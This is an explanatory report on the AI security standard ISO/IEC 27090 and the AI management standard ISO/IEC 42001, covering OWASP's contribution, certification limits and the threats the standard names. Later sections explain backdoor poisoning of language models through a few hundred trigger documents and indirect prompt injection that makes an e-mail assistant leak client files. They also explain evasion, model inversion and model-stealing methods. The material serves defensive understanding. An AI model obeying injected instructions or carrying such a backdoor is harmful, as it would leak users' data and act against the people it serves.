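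A formal liaison was meant to solve this problem. OWASP applied to CEN and CENELEC in January 2024, the European countries approved the application after six weeks, and OWASP signed the agreement that spring. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could receive documents, join meetings and submit contributions in its own name.

That agreement is with the European organizations, not with SC 27. Van der Veer's February 2024 slides list "ISO 27090" among the project's "active liaisons", but this can hardly mean the formal status defined in the ISO/IEC Directives, given what he told the board three months later. The only new outside liaison that SC 27 approved in October 2024 was with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership. SC 27 may have reached an agreement with OWASP at some other time, but there is no public sign of one. OWASP's *Connect with us* lists van der Veer as a working group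 member for ISO/IEC 27090, which lets him contribute to the drafting but gives him no editorial control.

It is harder to establish how much of the AI Exchange ended up in the standard, and the claims have grown over time. Van der Veer (2024), in *AI and OWASP*, reported a "78 pages contribution to ISO/IEC 27090". Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told the board that the project had been "successful in contributing" its security framework to the standard, and proposed a publicity campaign in the same message. OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page now describes the guide as the source that "shaped the global AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090".

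The 78 pages cannot all have gone into the DIS that ISO/IEC (2025) issued four months later, which had 46 pages in total. A contribution to a working group is a proposal or a set of comments, and the group may accept it, rewrite it, shorten it to a paragraph or reject it. The page count is evidence that van der Veer and his colleagues did a lot of work, but it gives very little indication of how much of that work the group kept.

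In the same slides, he wrote that CEN and CENELEC had adopted content from the AI Exchange "verbatim", but he described only a contribution to ISO/IEC 27090. This supports a cautious reading, since he would have had good reason to mention verbatim adoption by ISO if it had happened.

ISO's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 27090 names SC 27 as the responsible committee, and its abstract mentions no outside contributor. This is only weak evidence that OWASP did not contribute, because an expert's drafting becomes the committee's text and ISO does not need to credit material that is free of copyright. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (ISO27001security, 2026) counts more than 100 cited references in the final draft but does not say whether OWASP's AI Exchange is among them.

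The standard and van der Veer's work look similar where they can be compared from outside. Every threat that IsecT names in the published standard has a counterpart in his 2024 slides. Most of these are common terms in the research literature, so the matches prove nothing. "Output injection" is less common, and his framework has an entry for model output that contains an injection attack. The standard also has an annex that maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets, and one of his February 2024 slides is a table with columns for the same things. However, WG 4 had "throughout their lifecycle" in its scope by the committee draft, and such a table is an obvious way to organize the subject.

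The AI Exchange very likely influenced ISO/IEC 27090, and may even have "shaped" it. But every public claim of this influence comes from van der Veer or the project he leads. A buyer of the standard could test the claim by comparing the standard with the 2024 text of the AI Exchange, which the project developed openly on GitHub. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

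## The AI management standard and its link to information security, 2022 to 2026

Organizations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI, but not to ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC 42001 came out almost three years before ISO/IEC 27090 and sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk process and controls through which an organization develops or uses AI responsibly. The standard does not support treating the certificate as a sign that a company's AI is secure, though some certified companies present it that way.

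### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

National bodies voted on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC, 2023). IEC (2023) gives the publication date as 18 December, 17 days after the vote closed. The standard is 51 pages long and applies to any organization that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, so a bank that buys a chatbot can be certified, as can the company that trained the model.

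In the introduction to the published standard, ISO/IEC (2023) give three reasons why AI may need more than ordinary IT management. AI systems can make decisions automatically in ways that nobody can explain. Developers let data shape the system's behaviour instead of coding the logic. Some systems keep learning during use, so their behaviour changes.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organization first works out what its AI systems are for and what role it has in relation to each of them. It may be a provider, a producer (which includes developers, testers and operators), a customer, or a partner such as a data supplier, and the role affects which requirements and controls apply. Management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then have three tasks, which clause 6 makes them plan and clause 8 makes them carry out:

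- an AI risk assessment, which identifies and weighs the risks
- AI risk treatment, which selects controls for those risks
- an AI system impact assessment, which looks at what a system could do to individuals, groups and societies.

The remaining clauses cover resources, skills and documents, then monitoring, internal audit and management review, and finally correcting problems.

Annex A contains 38 reference controls under nine objectives. They fill four pages, and Annex B's guidance on implementing them fills another 25. The controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models. An organization may leave out controls it does not need and add its own. It records these choices in a Statement of Applicability, as under ISO/IEC 27001,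 but here the statement must also reflect every risk the organization has identified.

### What the standard says about security

No clause or annex title in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions security, but the introduction lists it first among the trustworthiness concerns that an organization needs processes to manage. The list also includes safety, fairness, transparency and data quality.

The standard also defines information security as the "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". ISO/IEC took this wording from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard of SC 27's family. ANSI reports that the 2026 edition replaced it and is no longer a terminology document. The definition remains valid for ISO/IEC 42001, which reprints it in full, but the SC 27 and SC 42 families no longer have the shared vocabulary that SC 42 had assumed.

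The introduction states that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes. An organization can take its approach to risk, the life cycle and data quality from other International Standards, accepted frameworks or its own experience. The standard also lacks technical detail. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical equipment, points out that the standard assigns no technical security levels to the parts of a system. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures.

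Auditors must still examine security. ISO/IEC (2025), which sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems, includes information security and cybersecurity among the subjects such a system covers. An organization must therefore manage the security of its AI to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but it must find most of the detail on how to do so elsewhere.

### Side by side with ISO/IEC 27001

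ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 look alike because ISO requires its management system standards to follow a harmonized structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core text. *LAAF* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as sharing a template with ISO/IEC 27001 rather than being derived from it.

| Part | Common to both | Particular to ISO/IEC 27001 | Particular to ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Relevant issues, interested parties, scope | Scope of the ISMS | Purpose of the AI systems, and the organization's role |
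| 5 Leadership | Management commitment, responsibilities | Information security policy | AI policy |
| 6 Planning | Risk assessment and treatment, objectives, planned changes | Risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information | AI risks, and an impact assessment |
| 7 Support | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, documents | Skills in information security | Skills in AI |
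| 8 Operation | Carrying out the plans, assessing risks again | Nothing further | Carrying out impact assessments |
| 9 Evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| 10 Improvement | Corrective action, continual improvement | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Annex A | Reference controls for the Statement of Applicability | 93 controls, with guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 | 38 controls, with guidance in Annex B |

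An organization that already has an ISMS can reuse much of it. It can use one document control procedure, one internal audit calendar and one management review for both subjects. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), supplier assessments also carry over. The certification body can combine its audits too, since ISO/IEC 42001 recognizes audits that cover two or more disciplines. In July 2026, iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that the technology group Dynascale had obtained both certificates after one combined audit, in which the auditors found no nonconformities.

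The savings are mostly in procedure. One internal audit programme can cover both standards, but someone who can check whether backups work may not be able to judge whether a training data set is fit for its purpose. The organization also has to go through two lists of reference controls, 131 in total. The lists overlap in places, for example on suppliers, but meeting a control on one list does not automatically satisfy the related control on the other.

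### Whose harm counts

The biggest difference is in clause 6. An ISMS protects information that matters to the organization, while the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on people whose only connection with the organization may be that its AI system makes decisions about them.

Suppose the accounting firm with the stolen laptops buys a model that selects tax returns for extra checking. Its ISMS covers the risk that someone reads the returns, tampers with the model or disables it. If nobody interferes with the model but it selects foreign-born clients twice as often as other clients with the same number of errors, no information has leaked or been altered, and the firm has no incident to record under its ISMS. The impact assessment should catch this. A competitor who copies the model, by contrast, harms the firm but none of its clients. Some attacks belong in both assessments.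 If someone poisons the training data so that the model overlooks certain clients, the firm loses the integrity of its data, and other clients face more than their share of checks.

ISO/IEC 42005 is a separate guidance standard for assessing a single AI system. Like other guidance standards, it cannot be used for certification. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which governs all of an organization's AI activities through policies, procedures and accountable people.

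Each management standard also has a companion on risk. ISO/IEC 27005 covers information security risks, and ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard that SC 42 completed in 2023, covers AI risks. ISO/IEC 23894 describes some AI problems, such as security flaws, as shared with conventional software and others as new, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). The new ones come from the way AI learns from data, makes decisions on its own and interacts with the real world.

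The two guides therefore overlap on attacks but differ elsewhere. For example, if a model has learned from bad data, staff using ISO/IEC 27005 are mainly concerned with the integrity of the data set, so they look for who or what could corrupt it. Under ISO/IEC 23894, they also have to consider data that nobody tampered with but that was a poor sample from the start. An organization can use one risk register for both guides, with the same likelihood scale, but it needs two consequence scales because a €50,000 loss to the firm and an unfair decision about a client can't be measured in the same unit.

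### The warning against more management standards

In its business plan of March 2022, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 warned of the "unnecessary proliferation" of management system standards. It asked JTC 1 to help curb their development and endorse only two, ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. The plan went to all of JTC 1 for its plenary in Tokyo that November. SC 42 was already working on a management system standard for AI when SC 27 wrote the plan, and ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023.

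The list of endorsed subjects includes only security and privacy, which leaves out AI. This is not an open conflict, however, because the warning does not mention SC 42 or AI, and its example of an unwelcome standard applies to a single sector, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

SC 27 argued that ISO/IEC 27001 is universal because its risk process can cover any threat to information. On this view, a new technology calls for new controls and guidance, not a whole new management system with its own audits and certificates. SC 27 also had an interest in the outcome, since the plan describes ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 as bestsellers and calls their market position an outstanding achievement. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) independently supports the argument, at least for security. It proposes starting from the ISMS and sorting the measures that address AI security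 risks into existing controls, additions to existing controls, and new controls.

The case for SC 42 is that bias, opaque decisions and systems that change during use can harm people without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Extending ISO/IEC 27001 to cover these problems would have changed its purpose. The harmonized structure also weakens the complaint about duplication, and SC 42 presented its standard as a way to extend an organization's existing management structures. The *Interplay* paper comes close to this position. It secures the AI through the ISMS, then adds an AI management system for the other aspects of trustworthy AI, and expects this addition to take minimal effort.

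Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the organization. A company that worries only about attackers gains little from ISO/IEC 42001 beyond what it could get by adding AI threats to its ISMS, but ISO/IEC 27001 alone cannot cover the consequences when a company's models decide who gets a loan or a job. SC 27 was right about certificates accumulating, however. The Singapore-based app developer Vocalbeats.AI now holds three, for security, privacy and AI, all from the certification body TÜV SÜD, according to The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026).

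### Rules for the certification bodies

A certification body audits a company before issuing a certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do so. In February 2026, for example, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited the certification body DQS to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (DQS, 2026).

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. ISO (2025) says the new standard is meant to ensure that certification bodies have the necessary competence and rigour. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the standard sets specific criteria for their staff because the market is new.

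The additional rules cover auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest, remote audits, audits of several management systems at once, and the contents of the certificate. About 30 pages long, the document spends 14 on calculating how long an audit must take. Auditors' time is a large part of the price of a certificate, so without a minimum, a certification body could undercut its competitors by examining less.

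These rules were published 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 and eight months after the cloud provider AWS announced its accredited certificate in November 2024. The general rules already applied to such early audits, but ISO/IEC had no common requirement for how much an auditor had to know about AI.

Europe is now adopting both documents. In August 2026, DIN (2026) listed a German edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The European version of ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft that month (DIN, 2026). European adoption does not give a certificate legal force under the EU's AI Act. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, which a company can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Other European texts, still in preparation, are meant to provide that presumption.

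### How many organizations have a certificate

ISO's annual survey counted ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, which covers certificates valid on 31 December 2025. The survey includes only certificates from accredited bodies. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), published by the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards surveyed:

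| Standard | Subject | Valid certificates | Sites covered | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 | 2,419,972 | 2025 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 739,390 | 1,246,566 | 2025 |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 599,532 | 1,011,191 | 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | 179,877 | 2024 |

The ISO/IEC 27001 figure comes from the previous edition of the survey, as summarized in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). All standards outside the three largest have only about 330,000 certificates combined, so ISO/IEC 27001 can rank no higher than fourth by this measure.

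Global ACI does not give a separate number for ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), which announces the technology provider's own certificate, puts the total at fewer than 400 organizations worldwide, but it names no source, and the company had an obvious reason to make certification sound exclusive. If the number is roughly right, there are over 200 information security certificates for every AI management certificate. A low number would not be surprising, since accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 only began in 2024 and 2025, as *LAAF* notes.

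### Does a certificate show that an AI system is secure?

Companies rarely claim this outright, but many of their announcements suggest it. G-P (2026), which sells software for hiring people abroad, linked its certificate to "secure, compliant, and responsible" AI. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an article by the standards seller iTeh Standards, presents the standard under the heading of information technology security. Aventra Group went furthest, telling clients that its certified framework lets them skip months of their own vendor review.

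A certificate's wording is much more modest. DIN has its own ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from TÜV SÜD (2025), valid until August 2028. It certifies that DIN "has established and applies" an ISMS according to its Statement of Applicability, for the development, operation and support of certain digital platforms. It doesn't cover whether those platforms would withstand an attack, or anything DIN does outside that scope.

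Certificates for AI have the same limits. The one AWS announced in 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 without findings. This is good evidence that its management system for those services was still running a year later, but not evidence about any other AWS service. Certificates typically last three years with an annual surveillance audit, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), so an AI system can also change considerably between audits.

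A certificate would show that a particular AI system is secure only if the system was within the certified scope and the company had thought of the relevant attacks, judged them serious enough to treat, and chosen measures that work against a determined attacker. An auditor can confirm the scope, read the risk assessment and check that the company has put its chosen measures in place, but a management system audit does not require the auditor to attack the model.

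Two companies with similar customer service chatbots could therefore receive certificates with the same wording. One might spend a month trying to make its chatbot reveal other customers' orders and limit what the chatbot can look up. The other might rate this risk as low, give a plausible explanation, and do nothing. It would still pass if the auditor accepted its rating.

The research literature supports this reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a certificate attests to a documented, audited process for managing AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. *CEDAR-42001* makes the same distinction for security, and proposes that auditors add a separate technical diagnosis to each finding without changing the verdict on conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue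 from the German research organization Fraunhofer for assessing the properties of a single AI application step by step. ISO/IEC also distinguish between certifying a management process and certifying a product. They allow a product certification scheme to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid double testing, which would make no sense if the certificate already covered the product.

So the claim is wrong as usually implied, but the certificate still has some value for a customer who cares about security. A certified company has made somebody responsible for AI risks, has written those risks down, and has an outsider check the arrangements every year. *CORTEX* cites research by Biroğul on how adopting the standard can improve governance practices, although better governance does not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks.

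A company can also use the standard to make its security work more dependable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* recommends making red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, part of the AI management system. The auditor can then check that the tests took place, that management saw the results and that someone fixed the faults. A customer would learn more from the test results, the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability than from the certificate alone.

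### Where ISO/IEC 27090 fits in

Neither management standard includes the list of attacks that the second chatbot company needed. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to fill this gap for both. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard has about a page on each threat, covering the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

An organization can bring this material into either system during risk assessment and risk treatment. In the assessment, staff decide which threats apply to their AI. In the treatment, they choose mitigations and list them as controls in the Statement of Applicability, including any that are not in Annex A. An auditor can then hold the organization to them like any other control it has adopted. Staff can sort the mitigations into the three groups in the *Interplay* paper. For example, restricting access to model files is an existing control. Checking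 where purchased training data came from extends existing supplier checks. Testing whether a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document is new to most security departments.

An organization with only one of the two management systems can put all of this in that system. If it has both, it makes sense to assess each attack once, in the ISMS, and pass the result to the people who do the impact assessment. ISO/IEC 27090 suits this arrangement because, as IsecT observes, it covers attacks mainly from the point of view of the AI system's owner. ISO/IEC 27001 is written from the same point of view. The consequences for clients, job applicants or anyone else affected by a poisoned model fall under ISO/IEC 42001, and the organization has to work them out itself.

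## The threats covered by ISO/IEC 27090:2026

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of deliberate attack on AI systems. IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, names eight of them: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection. ISO sells the text, so the standard's descriptions of the attacks are not freely available.

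The best free substitute is OWASP's AI Exchange, the guide that van der Veer founded. Its opening chapter, *AI Security Overview*, describes its summary of the basics as completely aligned with ISO/IEC 27090. Nobody has tested that claim in public, and the standard may define some attacks differently from OWASP or the research literature.

### Structure and scope

The standard has three main clauses. Clause 5 is about applying information security to AI. In June 2026, ISO27001security quoted the clause's opening words from the final draft: "Attacks on AI systems can occur throughout the AI system life cycle". Clause 6 sets out the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with each other.

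Three annexes follow. Annex A maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets. Annex B covers the forms conventional attacks take against AI. Copying a model file from a server would be an example. Annex C covers federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their data.

The standard's stated objective, quoted in a notice on ISO27001security, is to recommend security measures by identifying threats and their consequences. ISO/IEC define its scope as covering organizations of any type and size that develop or use AI. What these organizations have to secure differs a lot. According to OWASP, a company that rents a hosted model still has to secure its own application, its prompts, the documents it feeds in and the permissions it grants. If it runs someone else's model on its own servers, it must also check where the model came from and protect the file. If it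 trains or adapts a model, it must also secure the training data.

OWASP sorts threats by the asset they harm and the point at which the attacker gets in. Sorted that way, the eight named threats look like this:

| Threat | What it harms | When it happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The model's behaviour | Development | A way to get material into the training data |
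| Model poisoning | The model's behaviour | Development, supply or operation | Write access to the model, or a place in its supply chain |
| Evasion | The model's behaviour | Use | The ability to submit inputs, and ideally a copy of the model |
| Prompt injection | The model's behaviour | Use | A way to get text in front of the model |
| Membership inference | Secrecy of the training data | Use | A person's record and detailed outputs |
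| Model inversion | Secrecy of the training data | Use | Detailed outputs, usually from many queries |
| Model stealing | Secrecy of the model | Any stage | Many queries, or access to the file |
| Output injection | Any connected system | Use | Influence over the output, and software that trusts it |

Attacks often combine several of these threats. OWASP gives the example of an intruder who breaks into a development environment, steals the model, experiments on it in private and then uses the results to attack the live system.

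### Data and model poisoning

An attacker may tamper with training data simply to make the model worse, which its developers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model then does what the attacker wants.

Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment on language models let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Under this assumption, larger models were harder to poison because they train on more data.

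Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter for each size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

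The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

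Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned examples at every level. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

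The experiments tested only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and changing language, and a more complex backdoor might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first phase of training survives the safety training that normally follows. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. Also, 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The study is therefore strong evidence that an attacker needs few documents, but weaker evidence about how much damage those documents would do in a finished product.

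Getting 250 documents into a training set is not hard if the developer collects text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. An attacker could also be one of the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied that route less.

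Detection before training means checking where data came from and filtering it. Reading a random sample is unlikely to help. If the documents in a set of 260 billion tokens average 1,000 tokens each, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. Software can scan everything, and gibberish is easy to filter out, but Souly and colleagues cite another team that made a model learn responses to specific prompts without including those prompts in the training data. After training, ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

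In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, but sources differ on what the term covers. The European draft for the AI Act, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, applies it to pre-trained components that a developer builds on. OWASP also includes tampering in the development environment and reprogramming a model already in operation. A digital fingerprint of the model file shows whether anyone has altered it since release, but not whether the supplier released a poisoned model.

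Federated learning gives attackers another way to poison a model. Suppose ten hospitals each train on their own patients' data and send proposed changes for a shared model to a coordinator, which applies the average. If the other nine hospitals' changes to one of the model's numbers cancel out, a dishonest hospital can move that number by 1 by sending a change of 10. The coordinator may notice such a large change, but smaller changes spread over many rounds are harder to spot, and the coordinator cannot inspect the data behind them because it never leaves the hospital. OWASP still lists federated learning among its controls because keeping data in separate places prevents a single break-in from exposing all of it.

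### Evasion

In evasion, the attacker alters only the input, and looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The condition limits the change in each input value to at most ε, so that a person would not notice the difference.

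Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on fixed examples. An attacker can use almost the same calculation to adjust the input and raise the loss while the model stays fixed. If the model only adds and subtracts brightness values, the attacker raises the loss most by shifting every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases it. A neural network has no such simple solution, but its gradient shows which small changes raise the loss fastest, and an attacker can follow it step by step.

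An attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradient. Without one, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries or develop the attack on a similar model, and such attacks often work on the target too. A stolen copy lets the attacker calculate the gradient directly and, OWASP adds, test attacks unnoticed.

The limit ε suits images, where small changes are invisible, but other inputs need a different limit. A client who wants to get a false tax return past the accounting firm's model can move an expense to another category, but cannot change a salary that the employer reports separately. The limit is then a list of the entries the client controls. The consequence depends on what the model decides, and in this case a false return goes unchecked.

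An operator can look for inputs unlike anything in the training data, or for a run of near-identical inputs from one user, which suggests someone is searching for a weak spot. An attacker who practices on a stolen copy of the model sends only the finished input, so the operator may have nothing to notice. In *ISO/IEC 27090*, IsecT criticizes the standard's emphasis on detection because general-purpose controls can work against attacks that nobody has detected. Evasion supports that criticism, since a rule requiring a person to approve every refund above a certain amount limits the damage whether or not anyone notices the attack.

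IsecT's summary classes both crafted prompts and crafted training inputs as evasion, though most researchers would call crafted training inputs poisoning. OWASP distinguishes evasion, which uses data that leads to a wrong decision, from prompt injection, which uses instructions.

### Membership inference

A model usually fits the examples it was trained on a little better than new ones. Membership inference uses that difference to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, submits it and looks at how confident the model is. The simplest test is:

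guess "member" if −ln p(y | x) < τ

The expression on the left is the loss, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer y for the record x. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.98 for one record and 0.70 for another, the losses are about 0.02 and 0.36. With the threshold τ at 0.1, the attacker guesses that the first record was in the training data and that the second was not.

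The fact that a record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. If the accounting firm trained its model only on the returns of clients the tax authority had penalized, anyone who learns that a person's return was in the training data also learns that the person was penalized.

The danger of the test depends heavily on its false alarm rate. Suppose the attacker has records for 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. A loose threshold that catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of the others will flag 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only about 1.5% of the people flagged were in the data. A strict threshold that catches 5% of members and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will flag five members and, on average, about one non-member. The attacker then misses 95 members but can be fairly sure that anyone flagged was in the data. A developer who reports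 only the test's average accuracy can therefore overlook a serious leak affecting a few people.

Some records have a low loss under any model, so the simple test can wrongly identify them as training data. A better test compares the record's loss with its losses under similar models, some trained with the record and some without it. The attacker needs their own data and computing power to train these models.

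The attack is hard to detect in operation because each query is an ordinary request about an ordinary record, though an operator might notice someone querying a list of people one by one. Testing for the attack before release is easier, since the developer knows whose records were in the training data and can measure how well the attack works.

### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to reconstruct all or part of it. In one version, the attacker searches for the input that produces the model's strongest response for a given label. If each label in a face recognition system corresponds to one person, the result may resemble that person's face. A label such as "suspicious tax return" covers many clients, so the result is a composite that matches none of them in particular.

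In another version, the attacker knows most of a record and wants the missing part. For each possible value v, the attacker combines how common it is with how well it explains what is already known:

P(v | known facts) ∝ P(v) × P(outcome | v, rest of the record)

Suppose 10% of the firm's clients claim medical expenses. An attacker knows that the firm selected one client's return for checking, and knows everything about the return except whether it includes such a claim. The model gives selection a probability of 0.95 if the return includes the claim and 0.40 if it doesn't. Weighting these by the 10% of clients who claim and the 90% who don't gives 0.095 and 0.36. The probability of a claim therefore rises from 10% to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.36), or about 21%, so the return still probably doesn't include one.

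The same calculation would work on a client whose return was never in the training data, because it relies on a general pattern. The guesses count as a leak of training data only if they are more accurate for people in the data than for comparable people outside it. If they are equally accurate, removing someone's record would not have protected that person.

IsecT describes membership inference and model inversion as ways to distinguish "and potentially manipulate" training data. Neither attack changes the data, but an attacker could use the results to plan one that does. The signs are long series of queries that vary one value at a time or steadily raise the model's confidence. OWASP describes a related attack on stored embeddings, the lists of numbers that many systems use to search documents. Someone who can read the embeddings may be able to recover the original text without querying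 the model, so monitoring the model would not detect this attack.

A language model can also reproduce passages of its training data in reply to a prompt, sometimes by accident. OWASP lists this separately as disclosure in output, and it may be one of the threats in ISO/IEC 27090 that IsecT does not name. SC 27 also covers several of these attacks in a companion standard on privacy. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, written when that standard was a draft, lists membership inference, model inversion, poisoning and the extraction of training data. ISO records that the draft has passed its enquiry ballot and can go forward as a final draft International Standard (FDIS).

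### Model stealing

Stealing a model file is a conventional break-in, but copying a model's behaviour through queries requires only the access that a customer has.

For a simple model, this takes only school algebra. Suppose the firm's model multiplies each of 200 entries on a tax return by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and shows the user the total. The attacker must find 201 numbers, the 200 weights and the constant. Each suitable query gives one equation, so 201 such queries reveal the model exactly.

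If the model shows only "check" or "don't check", each answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information. The attacker then needs at least 4,000 queries to learn the relative sizes of 200 weights to 20 bits each, which is precise enough to copy the decisions almost perfectly. Hiding the score means the attacker needs at least 20 times as many queries in this example, but 4,000 is still not many.

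A large neural network has too many unknowns for this, so the attacker instead trains an imitation, g, to minimize the average difference between g(x) and f(x) over the queries x sent to the original model f. The imitation is likely to be good on the kinds of input the attacker queried and unreliable on others. That may be enough for a competitor, such as a company that only needs the copy to translate legal contracts.

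The owner loses some of the value of the work and data that went into the model. IsecT's summary defines the threat more broadly, to include theft of training data, inputs and prompts.

Operators can watch for unusual numbers of queries and for queries spread evenly over all possible inputs, since those from ordinary users tend to cluster. But a large customer may also send huge numbers of varied queries, and an attacker can divide queries among many accounts.

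### Prompt injection

A language model produces text by estimating, again and again, the probability of the next token given everything before it:

p(next token | developer's instructions, user's question, documents)

The three parts reach the model as one sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give the developer's instructions more weight. But this is a learned tendency, not a rule that software enforces, so the model may still follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate them.

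In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material that the system will read later, such as an e-mail, a web page or a shared file. The victim is then a different user, who may never see the text.

Systems that search a company's documents and add the results to the prompt are particularly exposed. According to OWASP, an attacker only needs to get a document into the collection and never has to query the system. OWASP also warns that the search index often does not keep the access rights of the original files. The model can therefore receive passages that the user has no right to see.

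The consequence depends on what the system can read and do. OWASP uses the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together make it possible to leak sensitive data: the attacker's text reaches the model, the system has access to the data, and it can send information out. Suppose the accounting firm gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming e-mail, searches client files and sends replies. This assistant meets all three conditions, and a client's e-mail could contain an instruction to attach another client's file to the reply. If the assistant could only summarize the e-mail, the same instruction might at worst produce a misleading summary.

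A filter can look for text that resembles an instruction, but instructions can be phrased in many ways, and many legitimate e-mails contain them. OWASP advises organizations to assume that some injections will succeed despite filters. Comparing what the system does with what the user asked for may be more useful. For example, a request for a summary should not lead to an outgoing message with an attachment.

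### Output injection and the unnamed threats

Judging by OWASP's related entry, output injection is an attack in which the model's answer contains something harmful to the software that receives it. If a website displays a chatbot's answer without checking it, a visitor's browser may run any script the answer includes. The answer might also contain a link that carries confidential data to an outside server. IsecT describes both this attack and prompt injection as exploiting weaknesses in AI systems already in operation.

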